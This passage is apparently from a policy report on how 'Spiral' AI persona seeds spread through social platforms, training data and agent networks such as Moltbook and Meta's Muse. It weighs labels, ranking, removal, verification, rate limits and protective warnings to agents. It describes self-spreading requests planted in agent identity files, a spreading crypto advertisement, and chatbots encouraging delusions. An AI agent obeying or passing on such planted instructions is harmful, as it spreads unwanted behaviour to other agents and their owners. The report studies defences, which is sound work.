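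Nobody outside the companies knows how much Spiral text remains after they clean their training data. Removing duplicates would catch seeds that many people posted word for word, but not reworded ones. A filter that removes clumsy writing might miss the manifestos because chatbots write fluently. A developer could measure the effect of the Spiral posts by training two copies of a model, one with the posts and one without, and counting how often each produces a Spiral persona.

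It is also unclear whether developers treat votes as a sign of quality. If they do, ranking could influence what later models learn. Requiring at least a few upvotes would exclude most posts in the tiny Spiral subreddits that Lopez described, but keep a striking chatbot conversation that many users had upvoted. AI comments that outscored human ones, as La Cava and colleagues found in some subreddits, would also have an advantage.

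Votes are a poor measure of quality. In Xing and colleagues' data, a post's popularity was only weakly related to its quality as judged by a model, and training on popular posts damaged reasoning more than training on ignored ones. People can also buy votes. MediaPost's *Reddit Infiltrated By AI Stealth Marketing In Brand Citation Race* (2026) reports that Reddit removes nearly two million fake votes a day, so a developer who relied on votes would depend on Reddit to catch the fake ones.

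## Platform measures and the evidence for them

Most large platforms have rules about AI-generated content, written mainly to limit deception, abuse and low-quality posts. A rule that works against fake photographs may do little against Spiral seeds, because people who share seeds usually say that an AI is involved.

### What platforms do

Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, examined the published rules of 40 popular social media platforms. Between April and June 2025, they used a program to collect 2,518 web pages that mentioned AI, then sorted the passages about AI content on each platform by the action described. Twenty-seven platforms described at least one of six actions.

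| Action | Platforms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Apply existing rules to AI content | 25 | SoundCloud's ban on impersonation covers impersonation with AI |
| Require disclosure or add labels | 18 | YouTube requires creators to disclose realistic AI scenes |
| Give users information or controls | 17 | Pixiv lets users hide AI work in search results |
| Control the output of the platform's own AI tools | 14 | TikTok labels videos from its AI Alive tool |
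| Limit payment for AI content | 6 | Medium bars AI writing from its paid program |
| Restrict AI content that breaks no other rule | 5 | Stack Overflow bans AI-written answers |

These counts cover what platforms had announced by mid-2025, which may differ from what they enforced. Only 17 of the platforms had their own AI tools, so most platforms with such tools described some control over them. None of the six actions limits how many times users can pass an item on.

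Some newer rules go further. On July 31, Snap's *Rewarding Authentic Creativity on Spotlight* (2026) announced that Snapchat would no longer recommend wholly AI-generated videos in Spotlight, its public video feed. Videos that people edit with Snapchat's own AI tools remain eligible. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Can the apps stop AI slop?* that Pinterest lets users reduce the AI content in their feeds, YouTube limits payment for AI copies of other creators' work, and X limits payment for AI deepfakes.

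On Reddit, volunteer moderators add rules for their own subreddits. The moderators of r/biohackers banned standalone posts about certain products. They could enforce the ban without proving that an AI had written a post, but it also blocked posts from people with honest questions about those products.

### Labeling laws in the EU and China

The EU's labeling duties come from Article 50 of its AI Act, which has applied since August 2, 2026. Companies that provide generative AI must put machine-readable marks in its output. Systems already on the market had until December 2 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Organizations and professionals who use AI must visibly label deepfakes. They must do the same for AI text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless someone has reviewed the text and taken responsibility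 for it. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover.

People who use AI only for personal purposes do not have to label what they post, so the law would not affect most Spiral users. Platforms that only host other people's content are also outside Article 50, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to reduce systemic risks. It lists prominent labels for deepfakes as one way to do so but does not require them.

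China requires platforms themselves to label AI-generated content. It began enforcing its rules on September 1, 2025, according to Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025). Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content* (2025) explains that platforms must label content as confirmed AI-generated if the file contains a hidden mark, as possible if there is no mark but a user says AI made it, and as suspected if the platform finds other evidence. These labels let platforms show uncertainty, but people whose own work is labeled "suspected" may still feel accused.

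### Labels

Platforms still miss much of the content they say they label. For *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) made images and videos with ten popular AI tools and uploaded them to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. Within 24 hours, the platforms had labeled 36 of the 59 uploads. Instagram labeled 14 of 17, but X labeled only 7 of 17. TikTok and YouTube say they read C2PA, a common type of provenance mark, yet neither labeled the OpenAI files uploaded to it, which carried C2PA marks.

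The researchers also classified 500 public posts, most of them found by searching for subjects such as war and elections. The platform had labeled only a third of the deepfakes, and the deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views.

Labels could slow public posting by making readers less willing to share content. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite studies in which people engaged less with labeled content, and this lower engagement also gives creators a reason to hide their use of AI. Other studies they cite found that labels can make people doubt true claims accompanied by AI images. Labels can also make unlabeled AI falsehoods more believable, which is a particular concern when most deepfakes have no label.

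An AI label on Spiral posts would give readers little new information, since the persona often signs the post. Some readers may be interested because an AI wrote it. A notice explaining that a text is meant to call up a certain persona would be more informative, but nobody seems to have tested one.

Machine-readable marks could also affect how patterns spread through training data, by helping developers recognize AI output when they collect posts. However, Rijsbosch and colleagues found that platforms removed most marks during upload, except those that Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools can read. A mark also does not show whether a text contains a harmful pattern.

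When a file has no mark, a platform has to rely on a detector, which can mistake human work for AI output. Suppose 5 percent of a million posts are AI-generated, and a detector flags 90 percent of the AI posts and 1 percent of the human ones. It would flag 45,000 AI posts and 9,500 human posts, so about one label in six would be wrong. Gao and colleagues found only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo, that described a way to contest a mistaken AI label.

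Labels about content can be even less accurate. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (Sekwenz, 2026) cites a study of TikTok's COVID-19 warnings in which 37.3 percent of the videos examined had a warning even though their information was benign. Another 7.7 percent contained harmful or misleading information but had no warning.

### Lower ranking, feed controls and payment

Ranking a public post lower reduces how many people see it without removing it from the platform. This should work best on patterns that spread through public posts with large audiences, and least well on those that people pass on through links or private messages. The feed experiments on X didn't test whether lower ranking stops people from copying an AI-originated pattern.

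Snapchat's new rule should reduce the audience for AI videos, but Snap gives no figures on its effect and acknowledges that no detection system is perfect. A creator might get around the rule by adding a few seconds of real footage, so that the video is no longer wholly AI-generated. The rule also depends on a video's origin rather than its message, so it excludes a harmless AI cartoon from recommendations but allows a video of a person reading a Spiral manifesto aloud.

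Medium and Yelp rely more on demoting AI text than on finding and removing all of it. Gao and colleagues see this as a practical response to unreliable detection. A mistaken demotion does less harm than a mistaken deletion, but the writer may never find out about it and so have no chance to contest it.

Feed controls avoid this problem by leaving the choice to each user, though the people who choose to see less AI content may be the least likely to copy it. Suppose 30 percent of users hide AI content completely, and they would otherwise have adopted a pattern at a fifth of everyone else's rate. Total adoption then falls by only about 8 percent.

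Limits on payment reduce the incentive to mass-produce AI content, but they would do little about Spiral posts, which people mostly seem to publish out of conviction. The limits can also cost a wrongly accused writer income, since Medium allows no appeal when it expels a writer from its paid program for breaking its AI rules.

### Sharing limits

A platform can limit sharing without reading a message or deciding whether AI wrote it, so the limit can work in encrypted chats and can't produce a false accusation of AI use. The WhatsApp simulations suggest that such limits mainly delay highly contagious messages. They also slow urgent warnings and true news.

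Reddit could try a similar limit on cross-posting. If a user who now introduces a persona in ten subreddits with similarly sized audiences could choose only two, the persona would reach 80 percent fewer people. Adoption would fall by less if the user chose the two most receptive subreddits. A chatbot can reword a post for each subreddit, so a rule against identical posts would be easy to avoid. A cap on all new posts would be harder to avoid but would also affect ordinary users who post a lot.

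### Removal

Platforms report removing synthetic media far more often than labeling it. Sekwenz examined the EU's public database of moderation decisions. By late April 2026, platforms had filed 153 million statements there about content tagged as synthetic media. About 130 million were for removals, 19 million for demotions and 1.4 million for labels. Facebook filed more than three quarters of the statements, so they mostly reflect one platform's practice. Sekwenz cautions that a platform may have removed an item for a reason unrelated to AI, and may add labels that it doesn't report.

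Removing content affects public posting, and it also affects training data if it happens before a developer collects the posts. The studies of Reddit's bans support closing whole communities more than deleting single posts.

A wider ban also removes lawful speech, since most Spiral manifestos break no law. Deleting them may reinforce their authors' fears. A ban on everything that resembles a manifesto would also remove posts that quote one to criticize it.

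A reminder before posting may prevent some violations without the platform having to delete anything. Stack Overflow tested a banner that told users about its ban on AI-generated content. Gao and colleagues quote the company's finding that fewer posts were flagged for AI use, while the banner had no significant effect on answer rates. Flags may have fallen because users stopped pasting in AI answers or because they disguised them better.

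If the platform's own AI tool produces the pattern, the platform can refuse requests for it instead of removing the results later. X eventually did this with Grok's account, though people could still make sexual images on Grok's separate website.

### Account verification

Verification requires an account's owner to prove something, such as their legal identity or control of a phone number. It can stop one operator from posing as many independent sources, both in public posting and in agent networks, but it doesn't prevent a sincere user from spreading a pattern.

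A weak check adds little, as the nearly empty X accounts behind many Moltbook agents suggest.

A platform could gain more by verifying owners and counting votes per owner rather than per agent, because one operator would then find it harder to fake a post's early lead. An operator could still buy or borrow other people's identities.

The main drawback is the loss of anonymity. Some people may discuss an embarrassing attachment to a chatbot only under a pseudonym, and a database of real names could leak. An outside service could reduce this risk by confirming that an account belongs to a distinct person without telling the platform who that person is.

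### Rate limits

A rate limit caps how often an account can post, comment or send messages, so it affects both public posting and contact between agents. Like a sharing limit, it can be applied without judging content. On Moltbook, as elsewhere, a written limit has little effect unless the server enforces it.

Owners can easily evade per-account limits by opening more accounts. Even if Moltbook had strictly enforced its cap of 100 comments a day per account, an owner with 88 agents, the average that Wiz found, could have posted 8,800 a day. A limit per owner would prevent this, but it depends on reliable verification of owners and could hamper useful bots, such as those that help moderators.

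Even a strict limit on new contacts may only delay a contagious pattern. In the *Mind Viruses* experiments, a request in an identity file could spread if each adopter met at least two new agents. An agent limited to one new contact a day would reach that number in two days. The delay is useful if someone is looking for the pattern and can remove it from the files.

### Warnings to agents

A short protective warning stopped nearly all the self-spreading requests in the same experiments, which makes it the best-tested measure against agent-to-agent spread. It requires few resources, and no one has to read the agents' messages. However, it works only on agents whose owners or operators include it, and attackers can leave it out of their own. It may also fail against patterns that contain no explicit request to be copied.

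Warnings can also cause false alarms. A genuine security notice might include a request to install an update and tell other agents about it, and agents following the warning would refuse. An operator could deliver such notices through a separate channel that agents can verify, but anyone who took control of that channel could reach every agent.

### Private spaces

Members of a private group may discuss illness, sexuality or politics because they expect outsiders not to read what they write. A platform that scans these groups for AI personas breaks that expectation for everyone in them. The platform can technically read messages on an unencrypted server, but to scan an encrypted chat it would have to weaken the encryption or check messages on users' devices.

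Like a training-data filter, a scanner would raise many false alarms if its target were rare. Staff would then have to read the private conversations of innocent groups to find the few harmful groups.

Measures that don't involve reading messages seem easier to justify. A platform could limit group size, the number of invitations a member can send, or the number of groups a message can reach at once. These limits would slow the pattern's spread between groups but would not stop a few committed members from reinforcing it inside one. They would also restrict support groups and political organizers.

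Members could report messages themselves. This preserves confidentiality for everyone else, but it is least likely to work when all the members are enthusiasts. Friends and relatives are more likely to notice a problem, but they usually aren't members. Platforms could offer them advice without giving them access to the group or revealing its members.

Chatbot companies' software, however, already processes the private conversation, so they can train a model not to encourage delusions without having an employee read anyone's chat. For patterns that mostly begin in private conversations, such training may do more good than monitoring the groups where users later meet.

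### Meta's plan for a Muse network

Meta launched Muse, its personal AI agent, in early September 2026. By late October, more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up an agent. On an earnings call that month, Mark Zuckerberg said Meta wanted to create "a large-scale Muse network as quickly as possible," so that agents could work together for people and businesses. Yildirim (2026) notes in *Zuckerberg Wants To Build A Giant Online Network Of AI Agents* that it is unclear what this collaboration will involve.

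On Moltbook, many owners run their own agents and choose the model and instructions. Meta provides Muse as a finished service and would also run the network, so it could probably add a warning to every agent, limit which agents can contact each other, or delete a harmful text from the agents' stored files. Reddit's moderators have no comparable power over the people who post there.

That control also lets a single mistake reach every agent, much as Moltbook's instruction file probably spread the phrase "my human." If a faulty Muse instruction produced a harmful habit in 1 percent of 10 million agents, 100,000 agents would have the habit before any agent had copied another. Limiting contact between agents would not prevent these cases, so Meta would need to test instructions on a small group first and be able to withdraw them quickly.

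Useful cooperation may be hard to separate from unwanted spread in shopping, the most common use of Muse. The average purchase is over $200. An agent that tells others about a good offer might be doing what its owner wants or passing on an advertisement designed to spread, like the cryptocurrency one in the *Mind Viruses* experiments. Meta also has a commercial interest in letting agents communicate freely, since Zuckerberg presents the network as a reason to sign up more users before charging everyone.

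As a precaution, Meta could let agents exchange only fixed fields, such as a product, a price and a delivery date. A persona or a request to copy a message would be hard to fit into these fields. Meta would lose some of the flexibility that makes language models useful, and adding a free-text field for comments could reintroduce the problem. No published experiment compares fixed-field messages with free-text ones.

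Monitoring the agents' conversations would be intrusive. Yildirim reports that researchers have accused Muse of keeping detailed files on the people in its users' lives, and that one user said Muse had analyzed private texts without permission. Messages between agents could therefore contain information about people who never signed up. Meta could instead count how often similar instructions appear across agents' files and examine a conversation only when an instruction spreads unusually fast. This would still require Meta to process private files, and the count could miss reworded instructions.

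The EU's labeling law would do little to reveal what the agents send each other. The Commission's guidelines require an agent that deals with people to disclose that it is an AI and whom it acts for. They exempt background exchanges between AI systems if the output is not meant to reach a person. A pattern could therefore pass unlabeled through many agents before one repeated it to its owner.

### What outside researchers would need

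EU law gives researchers a right to some platform data, but that data leaves out AI labels, so Rijsbosch and colleagues collected posts through new accounts instead. To study spread, researchers would also need to know how many people saw a post and did nothing, where the feed placed it, and when moderators removed it. Platforms could provide much of this as totals, without names or private messages.

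For an agent network, researchers would also need dated copies of the instruction files and the number of separate owners behind the agents. Zerhoudi and colleagues could study Moltbook's changes only because a web archive had saved its files. If Meta keeps Muse's instructions secret, outsiders won't know whether a new habit came from other agents or from Meta.

Incident reports would help by documenting how a pattern spread, which the EU database of individual moderation decisions does not do. A useful report would record when the pattern first appeared, how many people or agents took it up, which model and instructions they were using, and whether it reappeared elsewhere after the platform acted. Reports of patterns that died out would also be valuable, since researchers otherwise see mostly the successful ones. To avoid spreading a working seed, a platform could share the seed's exact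 wording only with researchers who need it.

To find out whether a measure works, a platform would have to randomly assign users to the measure or an alternative. Suppose one in 1,000 users who see a seed tries it, and ranking the seed lower would halve that rate. A trial would need about 47,000 users in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Platforms routinely have that many users, but academic teams that recruit volunteers rarely do.

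Assigning users individually would not be enough if those in one group could pass the pattern to those in the other. Salganik and colleagues avoided this problem by dividing listeners into separate "worlds." Meta could do the same with 40 separate networks, each made up of 10,000 Muse agents whose owners had agreed to take part. It could warn the agents in half of the networks, introduce a harmless phrase into all 40, and count how many agents were still using it a month later. The trial would involve 4 percent of 10 million agents. It would provide 40 independent results rather than 400,000, since agents within a network influence each other. A harmless phrase might also spread more easily than a harmful one.
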